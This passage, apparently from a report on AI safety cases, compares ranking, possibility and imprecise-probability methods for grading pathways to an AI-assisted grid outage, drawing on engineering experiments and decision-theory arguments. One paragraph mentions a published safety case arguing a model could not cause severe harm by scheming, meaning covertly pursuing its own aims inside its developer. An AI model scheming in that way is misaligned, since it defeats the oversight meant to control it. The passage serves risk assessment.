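The claim has no margin on route 1. When testers repeatedly got usable help from the model, A's rank fell to 0 and route 1's fell to 4, so the company can't make this claim for an ordinary release. It needs new tests showing that the extra safeguards bring A's rank back to at least 1.

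Doubts about the argument can also lower the outage's rank. Suppose a reviewer suspects that one administrator's password can disable all three of the operator's protections. If it can, the outage's rank falls to 3. If such a password would be mildly surprising (rank 1), the outage's overall rank is at most 1 + 3 = 4, and the top claim is false. To support the claim, the company has to find enough evidence against the shared password to give it a rank of at least 2.

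More generally, if a defeater would lower the outage's rank to r, the company must disbelieve that defeater with a rank of at least 5 − r. Reviewers can use this rule to judge how thoroughly the company has to refute each objection. The rule also makes very high ranks suspect, because a company that claims a rank of 20 for a catastrophe has to disbelieve almost as firmly that its own argument contains any serious mistake.

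An analyst who can't defend adding the ranks could instead make an ordinal claim, for example that every identified route includes a step at least as surprising as a week-long storm outage. Step C makes this claim true for both routes, even after the alarming test result. But C concerns only the operator, so the claim would still be true if the company removed all its safeguards, which makes it nearly useless for a decision about the company's own defences.

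### What a reviewer must check

Before accepting the claim, a reviewer should check four things:

1. The scale's anchors. Do the experts place the reference events at the same levels, and would they place new ones consistently? If the case adds ranks, does a rank of 3 really surprise them as much as three independent events of rank 1?
2. The completeness of the routes. The top claim covers only identified routes, so the reviewer needs a separate reason to believe that an outage by any other route also has a rank of at least 5.
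3. The firmness of the evidence. For each grade, the case should state which results support it, how many different methods produced them, and what result would have changed the grade.
4. The threshold. The company should have recorded the 5, and the reasons for it, before it saw the test results.

The company should also settle its list of steps in advance. Otherwise, after an unwelcome test result, it could restore route 1 to rank 5 by splitting the break-in into smaller steps and ranking each separately. If it changes the threshold or the steps for a good reason, it should show the result under both the old and new versions.

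The reviewer can't derive the threshold from the ranks, because the threshold depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. A regulator might reasonably insist that an outage caused with the model's help be more surprising than one caused by a storm, which would require a rank of at least 4. A threshold of 5 is stricter, but the company shouldn't decide alone whether it is strict enough.

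### Words for risk in laws and company documents

Companies and regulators often describe risk with words such as "plausible", "foreseeable" and "very low". These could be levels of a plausibility ordering if a law or a company defined them that way. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 recommend assessing systemic risk but largely leave the details of the method undefined. The EU's Code of Practice calls for risk estimation and risk modelling with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define those methods either. Each developer therefore has to choose its own scale, and two developers could use the same word for different levels.

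The three terms also mean different things. "Foreseeable" means that someone could have thought of an event in advance, though the event may still be very surprising, as the analyst found the month-long blackout. "Plausible" is usually a cut-off, so analysts can use it to choose which routes to study but not to rank them. "Very low" implies a scale with other levels, and a reader needs to know what they are and whether they describe probability, harm or both.

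A reader can check whether a document uses words like "plausible" and "very low" to rank events consistently by comparing its statements about related events. A broad event must be at least as plausible as any narrower event it includes. A company would break this rule, or change the meaning of its scale, if it called an outage caused using a stolen copy of its model "plausible" but called the risk of an outage by any route "very low". Each word should also match equally surprising reference events in the chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

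Readers of existing safety documents sometimes have to define terms themselves. Google DeepMind published a case that its model could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, when used inside the company. Outside reviewers had to assume that "severe harm" meant more than $1 billion of damage. Barrett and colleagues set a limit of $10 million for the fictional robotics company, so DeepMind's claim could be true and still offer that company little reassurance.

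*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds the same fault in "unacceptable risk" and suggests defining the term by a probability and an amount of damage. It also warns, in its checklist, against using a word such as "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) more strictly in a top claim than in the claims below it.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which run from ASL-1 to ASL-5, come closer to a defined ordering, but they rank AI systems by how dangerous they are and don't show which of two routes to an outage is more plausible. "Severe" and "unacceptable" don't rank routes either. A company that wanted its terms to rank routes could publish them in order, with a reference event for each. A regulator could then ask several companies to grade the same list of events.

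## Testing orderings against probability

A company can define its levels of plausibility carefully, apply them consistently, and still rank pathways to AI catastrophe worse than it would have with rough probabilities. To find out which method ranks better, researchers have to use both on the same problems and compare the results. They can't do this with AI catastrophes, but engineers have done it with vibrating structures, towers of dominoes and cars that won't start.

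### Designing against failure

In 1999 the engineer Efstratios Nikolaidis and several colleagues presented *Comparison of Probabilistic and Possibility Theory-Based Methods for Design Against Catastrophic Failure*, and a journal version followed in 2004. For systems with a sharp boundary between survival and failure, they found that probabilistic methods produced better designs when there was enough information, but possibility-based methods could do better when there was little.

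A main reason, in their view, is that a designer who knows little can more easily find the most cautious possibility model that fits her information. She gives a possibility of 1 to every value she can't rule out. Probability has no obvious counterpart. Even a neutral-looking uniform distribution isn't cautious if the true values cluster where the system fails.

*Comparing Probabilistic and Fuzzy Set Approaches for Designing* (2000), a Virginia Tech dissertation with similar findings, describes two test problems, a system with a vibration-absorbing tuned damper and a stack of dominoes. In both, failure occurs only when the uncertain quantities fall within narrow ranges.

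Probability estimates can be badly wrong when a system fails only within a narrow range. Suppose a machine fails if its frequency is between 13 and 14 hertz, and its frequency follows a bell curve with an average of 10. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2 hertz, the machine has about a 4.4% chance of failing. A designer who estimates the standard deviation at 1 hertz will calculate a chance of only about 0.13%. With five measurements, she has about a 9% chance of getting an estimate that low or lower. The dissertation's problems were tailored to show this weakness, so we can't infer from them how often it matters in practice. The dissertation recommends combining the two methods when information is scarce.

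Another Virginia Tech dissertation, *Experimental comparison of probabilistic methods and fuzzy sets for designing under uncertainty*, made the comparison in a laboratory. Both designs attached small masses to a truss, a framework of bars, to limit its vibration. One placed the masses to minimise the probability of failure and the other to minimise its possibility. In tests on 29 copies of each, the probabilistic designs were significantly more reliable. This comparison wasn't neutral either, because the experimenters had picked problems in which the two designs' calculated probabilities of failure were far apart, so that a few tests could measure a difference. The result shows that those calculations were about right, but not that minimising probability would work better on a typical problem.

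The two methods also reduced risk in different ways. The probabilistic method directed the most effort at the kinds of failure that were easiest to prevent. The possibilistic method directed effort at making all kinds of failure equally possible, because the possibility of failure depends only on its most possible kind. Under this method, the company in the outage example would spend money on preventing A (help from its own service) until A was no more possible than T (theft of a copy), even if the same money could almost eliminate theft.

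Possibility may seem a safer choice than probability. The method in *A Design Optimization Method Using Possibility Theory* (2005) gave a more cautious design than conventional methods did with several probability distributions. An overview, *Possibility and evidence theory‐based design optimization*, also reports that possibility-based designs are more cautious and suggests this may suit design against catastrophic failure.

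Nikolaidis and colleagues found that whether possibility is more cautious than probability depends on the system. Possibility tended to be more cautious about systems that fail only if many unfavourable events coincide. It could be less cautious about systems that can fail in many ways, because it ignores the number of ways. If AI could cause a catastrophe through many pathways that each require many events, both effects apply, so an analyst can't assume that possibility will be more cautious.

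### A contest with dominoes

In *Using data bases to test methods for decisions under uncertainty*, Haftka, Rosca and Nikolaidis (2004) found a way to run such tests with less effort by inventing a decision for which the data already exist. Rosca had built 50 domino towers, stacking each until it fell, and 16 competitors had built 90 towers between them. In the invented contest, Rosca guarantees a height in advance. She wins if she reaches it and a randomly chosen competitor doesn't beat it by more than a fixed handicap. For example, with a guarantee of 32 dominoes and a handicap of 5, she wins if her tower has at least 32 dominoes and the competitor's has no more than 37. That happens in 43% of the 4,500 possible pairings of her towers with theirs.

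Each method had to choose the guarantee. The probabilistic method fitted a curve to the heights, either a normal distribution or a gamma distribution, which can be lopsided. The possibilistic method used a triangle, with a possibility of 1 at the average height and 0 at the extremes. In one version of the test, both methods had all the data. In the other, they had five of Rosca's heights and five of the competitors', and the experimenters repeated the test with 80 different samples. These are the average chances of winning over five handicaps:

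| Data for each choice | Probability, gamma | Probability, normal | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 140 towers | 52.9% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Five towers from each side | 49.5% | 49.7% | 49.1% |

The differences are tiny, although the scoring favoured probability. The probabilistic method was set up to maximise the chance of winning, which was also the score. It was also given the types of curve that fitted the heights, even when it had data on only five towers from each side. Haftka and colleagues had expected possibility to compare better with probability when data were scarce, but it didn't. This counts against the earlier finding that possibility can do better with little information, though a designer who doesn't know the right type of curve might do worse with probability.

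The methods gave different results when one side was much less predictable than the other. Suppose Rosca nearly always builds about 33 dominoes high, but a competitor might build almost anything. The competitor will then fail to beat her about half the time, whatever reasonable height she guarantees. The probabilistic method therefore lowers her guarantee to about 30, which she will almost certainly reach, and she wins about half her contests.

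Under the possibilistic method, Rosca aims for the height at which the two ways of losing are equally possible. This is close to 33, which she fails to reach about half the time, so her chance of winning drops to 26%. The contrast between the methods depends on the competitors typically building slightly higher towers than Rosca. If they had typically built lower ones, greater uncertainty would have pushed both methods in the same direction.

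Analysts of AI risk normally know more about some dangers than others. The analyst of the outage has years of records about break-ins and almost nothing about model theft. A method that balances possibilities may lead her to put effort into the danger she understands least, whether or not that effort does much good.

### Finding the fault in a car

In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) tested ranks using a computer model of a car that won't start. The model has nine faults, such as a bad battery or an empty tank, and three entries for unlisted causes. It also has ten observations a mechanic might make, such as whether the lights work. Each fault has a prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone looks at the car.

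In one test, all the probabilities in a fault-diagnosis model were converted to ranks, one rank for each factor of ten, and both versions were run on 116 cases. The ranked version returned the set of faults with the lowest rank, which contained seven faults on average with one observation and 1.2 with ten. To compare it with the numerical version, a probability of 1 was divided equally among the faults in the set. Both versions gave the true fault an average probability of about 15% with one observation and about 47% with ten.

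In these cases the faults were very rare, with an average prior probability of 0.04%. Henrion and colleagues then repeated the test with more common faults:

| Average prior probability of a fault | Ranks compared with probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.04%, 0.4%, 1.8% and 3.4% | Almost the same |
| 8.9% and 21.4% | Clearly worse |

One likely cause is that each rank covers a factor of ten, so faults with probabilities of 12% and 90% both get rank 0.

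Ranks could still lose accuracy for the analyst, even though catastrophes are rare, because she grades the steps of a pathway and some of those are common. The break-in, B, has a 20% chance once the group has the model's help, so it would fall in the range where ranks lost accuracy.

The test also leaves out the hardest part of the analyst's job, which is ranking pathways when she has no probabilities. Henrion and colleagues derived their ranks from probabilities they already had, so they measured how much rounding worsens a diagnosis. They didn't test ranks that are wrong from the start, as the analyst's may be. The car model is also simple, with short chains of cause and effect, and Henrion and colleagues want to see the test repeated on larger models.

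Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared how ranks and probabilities ordered the faults in a similar car model. When each rank covered a factor of five in probability, the two orders matched in all eight reported situations, apart from ties. When each rank covered a factor of fifty, the two most likely faults swapped places in three situations. In one of these, the fuel gauge reads empty, the lights work and the engine turns over. An empty tank was the most probable fault, as most drivers would guess, but the coarser ranks put the fuel pump first. The two methods differed more in the degree of belief they gave a fault than in which fault they put first. This supports using ranks mainly to put pathways in order, provided the analyst checks whether a finer unit would change the order.

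### Three aims on one power grid

Eisenberg and Alderson give an example in which different methods lead to different decisions. In any period, a community's power grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout that cuts off 15 megawatt-hours (MWh), a 5% chance of a larger one that cuts off 20 MWh, and a 0.1% chance of a severe one that cuts off 1,000 MWh. The community can afford one of three designs, each of which prevents one kind of blackout.

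| Design | Expected loss (MWh) | Probability of losing at least 20 MWh | Worst case (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| 1: prevents moderate blackouts | **2** | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| 2: prevents severe blackouts | 2.5 | 5% | **20** |
| 3: prevents larger blackouts | 2.5 | **0.1%** | 1,000 |

Design 1 has the lowest expected loss, design 2 the mildest worst case and design 3 the lowest probability of failure. Eisenberg and Alderson associate the worst case with possibility and the other two measures with probability. However, the table doesn't test one scale against the other, because all three measures come from the same list of blackouts. The worst case is the largest loss on that list, and finding it requires neither probabilities nor possibilities. The possibilities given in the example are the probabilities divided by 0.849, the probability of normal operation. The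 designs rank differently because the measures reflect different aims, and a planner with perfect probabilities would still have to decide whether she cares most about average losses, frequent failures or the worst blackout. Since the grid is hypothetical, there are also no actual blackouts to show which scale is more accurate.

Their other example comes closer to a conflict between scales. It adds a blackout of 25 MWh and sets the possibilities independently of the probabilities. The 20 MWh blackout has a probability of 5% and a possibility of 0.25, while the 25 MWh blackout has a probability of 4% and a possibility of 0.5. A planner who wants to avoid losing 20 MWh or more should prevent the 20 MWh blackout if she goes by probability and the 25 MWh one if she goes by possibility. The two sets of numbers can still both be correct, because a possibility can be an upper limit on a probability,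 and both probabilities here are well below their limits. If the planner trusts the probabilities, she doesn't need the looser limits.

An analyst who uses the same cut-off for probability and possibility may end up comparing two different lists of dangers. In the first example, suppose the planner ignores every blackout with a value of 0.001 or less on either scale. The severe blackout has a probability of exactly 0.001, so it drops out of the expected loss, which falls from 3.5 to 2.5 MWh although the grid has not changed. Its possibility is 0.0012, so it stays in the worst case.

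### Forecasting ozone

Researchers have also applied possibility theory to air-quality forecasting, where they can check forecasts against measurements. An experimental system translates weather data into words. A wind speed of one metre per second, for instance, might count as "calm" to degree 0.8. The system then applies rules that link these descriptions to ozone levels and combines the results into a degree of possibility for each level.

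The ozone forecasts are meant for people who would be badly affected by high ozone and want early warning. Several days ahead, the probability of high ozone may be too low to attract attention even when its possibility is already high. Warning people on the basis of possibility also produces more false alarms. If high ozone keeps occurring on days when its possibility was 0.1, the forecasts are wrong, but clean air on a day when high ozone was fully possible doesn't prove them wrong, because clean air may have been fully possible too. A forecaster could therefore avoid ever being wrong by calling every outcome fully possible, but those forecasts would be useless.

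### Whether uncertainty must be probabilistic

Some defenders of probability would say that no experiment is necessary, because any other way of grading uncertainty is irrational. Their best-known argument is the Dutch book argument, which the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed separately between the wars. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If the analyst treats her degrees of possibility after the break-in as prices, she will pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if there is no outage, $0.75 for one worth $1 if there is a short outage, and $0.25 for one worth $1 if there is a long outage. The tickets cost her $2 in total and exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose $1. To prevent this, her three prices have to add up to $1.

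The Dutch book argument assumes that the analyst has a single price for buying and selling each ticket. Somebody who knows little about power grids has good reason to buy only at a low price and sell only at a high one. If the analyst buys at a price equal to each outcome's necessity, she pays $0.25 for the first ticket and nothing for the others. If she sells, she charges a price equal to the outcome's possibility. No combination of these bets can guarantee her a loss. The argument therefore works against people who accept that every event has one fair price, which is the point in dispute. If her grades are purely ordinal, they don't give her any prices.

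A defender can correctly reply that people bet whenever they act. If the company buys a defence for $2 million, it is betting that the defence is worth the money. But the purchase doesn't determine an exact price, because it shows only that the company values the defence at $2 million or more.

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox offered an argument that doesn't involve money. He assumed that:

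1. the plausibility of a claim is a real number;
2. the plausibility of a claim determines the plausibility of its negation;
3. the plausibility of A, together with that of B given A, determines the plausibility of "A and B", which rises whenever either of them does;
4. different ways of calculating the same plausibility give the same answer.

With some further mathematical conditions, he showed that any such system is probability on a different scale.

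Possibility measures don't meet the second assumption. In the analyst's table for the break-in, "no outage" and "no outage or a short one" both have a possibility of 1, but their negations have 0.75 and 0.25. Measures that allow incomparable events fail the first assumption. Someone who uses two numbers for each claim, or sometimes none, can fairly say that Cox assumed what he should have argued for.

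Two-sided ranks come closer to meeting Cox's requirements. The two-sided rank of a negation is the same number with the opposite sign. The two-sided ranks of A and of B given A also determine that of "A and B", but raising one of them doesn't always raise the rank of the conjunction. If the analyst believes A with firmness 3 and B given A with firmness 1, she believes "A and B" with firmness 1, and more evidence for A doesn't change that. Cox's requirement that the conjunction become more plausible is reasonable here, since removing a doubt about A removes one way for the conjunction to be false. A defender of ranks can answer that the improvement is too small to show up on a coarse scale. That answer is good for two claims but poor for an inspector with a thousand, because small improvements can add up.

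The theorem also has a gap. Cox's proof assumes that the rule for "and" must work for every combination of numbers, but a finite list of events produces only some of them. In 1999 Halpern used this gap to construct a finite example that meets the theorem's usual conditions but can't be converted into probabilities. The mathematicians Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin have since proposed additional common-sense conditions that exclude his example. The counterexample weakens the claim that Cox's conditions require everyone to use probability, but it doesn't directly support possibility measures or ranks, which depart from those conditions for other reasons.

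In 1982, the statistician Dennis Lindley analyzed a way of scoring forecasts in which a person gives each event a number and receives a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the event occurs. His principle was that nobody should give a set of numbers if another set would produce a lower total penalty whatever happened. He proved, under fairly general conditions, that a fixed formula turns any numbers that pass this test into probabilities.

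For example, an analyst who knows nothing about the grid gives a possibility of 1 to both a long outage and its absence. One of these numbers will be right and the other wrong by 1, so her penalty on the Brier score, which squares each error, is 1 whether or not the outage happens. Giving both events 0.5 would have reduced her penalty to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 either way, so her possibilities are unreasonable by Lindley's principle.

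The score, however, treats the number 1 as a forecast that the event will happen, whereas she used it to mean that she knows of nothing that would prevent it. The pair of 0.5s scores better but hides her ignorance, as in Knight's urn example. Lindley's argument is a convincing reason not to publish degrees of possibility as if they were forecasts. It also points to a practical weakness, since a forecaster who has to give probabilities is penalized for being vague and one who gives possibilities may not be.

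Ranks have an argument in their favour similar to the Dutch book argument, but the risk is holding beliefs that can't all be true rather than losing money. As Kern-Isberner and colleagues noted, the axioms are equivalent to keeping beliefs consistent and closed at every threshold. In 2007 Huber extended this to changes of mind. He measured the firmness of a belief by the number of sources needed to overturn it. He then proved that a person's beliefs will stay consistent and closed, whatever sequence of evidence she receives, if and only if her degrees of firmness follow ranking theory and she revises them by its rules.

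Huber's argument also starts from a disputed requirement. Many philosophers find the author in the preface paradox sensible even though her beliefs are inconsistent, so they would reject that requirement, much as a defender of ranks rejects the single price. These arguments show that the analyst can't say how much a defence is worth without prices, and can't treat everything she accepts as a single consistent picture without closed beliefs. They don't show that she must use one scale for everything.

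### Imprecise probability

An analyst who wants prices but can't justify exact ones can instead use imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. She works with a set of probabilities, or with a lower and an upper limit for each event. The lower limit corresponds to the highest price at which she would buy a ticket on the event, and the upper limit to the lowest price at which she would sell one.

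In the outage example, if she puts B, the break-in, between 15% and 25% and knows nothing about A, T or C, the probability of G, the long outage, lies between 0 and 25%. If the operator's engineers could justify an upper limit of 10% for C, the failure to contain the attack, the upper limit for G would fall to 2.5%. The upper limit also rises with the number of routes, because the upper limits of separate routes add up.

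She can also compare costs with benefits. Suppose a long outage would cost $1 billion, and a defence that costs $2 million would halve its probability:

| Probability of a long outage | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% to 2.5% | $3 million to $12.5 million | Buy the defence |
| 0 to 0.3% | 0 to $1.5 million | Don't buy it |
| 0 to 2.5% | 0 to $12.5 million | Undecided |

An ordering can't produce any of these results. But imprecise probability requires limits that somebody can defend, and lower limits are especially hard to find for events that have never happened. The analyst had no reference class, tested model or calibrated expert for C, so the only defensible range may be 0 to 100%.

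She can still use her ordering. If she is sure only that A is more plausible than T, she can keep only the probabilities that make A at least as likely as T. As long as B and C are equally likely after either opening, route 1 is then at least as likely as route 2 under every remaining probability. This gives the same order as the ranks without assuming anything about the distances between them. The ranks also support stronger conclusions about combinations, such as that help from the model followed by a break-in is exactly as surprising as a theft, but those conclusions depend on the assumed distances.

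There is little evidence that imprecise probability leads to better decisions. Haftka and colleagues describe an experiment in which Walley asked 17 people to gamble on matches in the 1982 football World Cup. Those who used upper and lower probabilities did better than the only participant who used ordinary Bayesian probabilities. The method is also uncommon in practice, and Kutej and Rass leave it out of their main classification because they concentrate on methods that organisations commonly use to assess risk.

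The "undecided" row in the table shows one weakness of using a set of probabilities. Under a common rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if it is better on average under every probability in her set, so wide limits leave many options unranked. She can still choose by judging each option by the probability least favourable to it, but if the limits are 0 and 100%, this often amounts to preparing for the worst case.

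Indecision can also cost money. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this in 2010 with two bets. One loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The other wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. The first is favourable only if the event's probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Someone whose probability range runs from 10% to 80% therefore has no firm reason to accept either, and if the bets come one after the other, the rule permits her to refuse both. She could avoid this by planning the two decisions together, but a company that considers its defences one at a time may not notice that it needs to plan them together.

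Learning is a more serious problem for someone who starts with no information. Suppose testers get usable help from the model, and this result is nine times as likely if criminals could get help too (A) as if they couldn't. A person who gave A a probability of 50% should raise it to 90%, one who gave it 1% should raise it to about 8%, and one who gave it one in a million should raise it to about nine in a million. An analyst whose set contains every probability between 0 and 1 has to make all these changes at once. Her new set still contains every probability between 0 and 1, and no amount of further testing of this kind will narrow it.

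Walley's remedy, which applies to repeated trials, limits how much the starting probabilities can outweigh the evidence. After n trials with k successes, the probability of success on the next trial lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a fixed number, usually 1 or 2. If s is 2 and ten attempts to get help from the model all fail, the range is 0 to 17%. After a hundred failures, it is 0 to 2%. The analyst has to choose s, and the trials have to resemble the event she cares about. Attempts by the company's testers may not resemble attempts by criminals, and for T and C she may have no trials to count.

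Ranks don't get stuck this way. If the analyst starts with no opinion, A and its negation both have rank 0. When testers repeatedly get usable help, a result with a strength of 3, she believes A with firmness 3. But she can learn this easily because ranks can represent having no opinion in only one way. A colleague who had studied the model for a year and found the evidence evenly balanced would also assign rank 0 to both. Sets of probabilities can represent the difference between the two people, since the colleague's range would be narrow and close to 50%.
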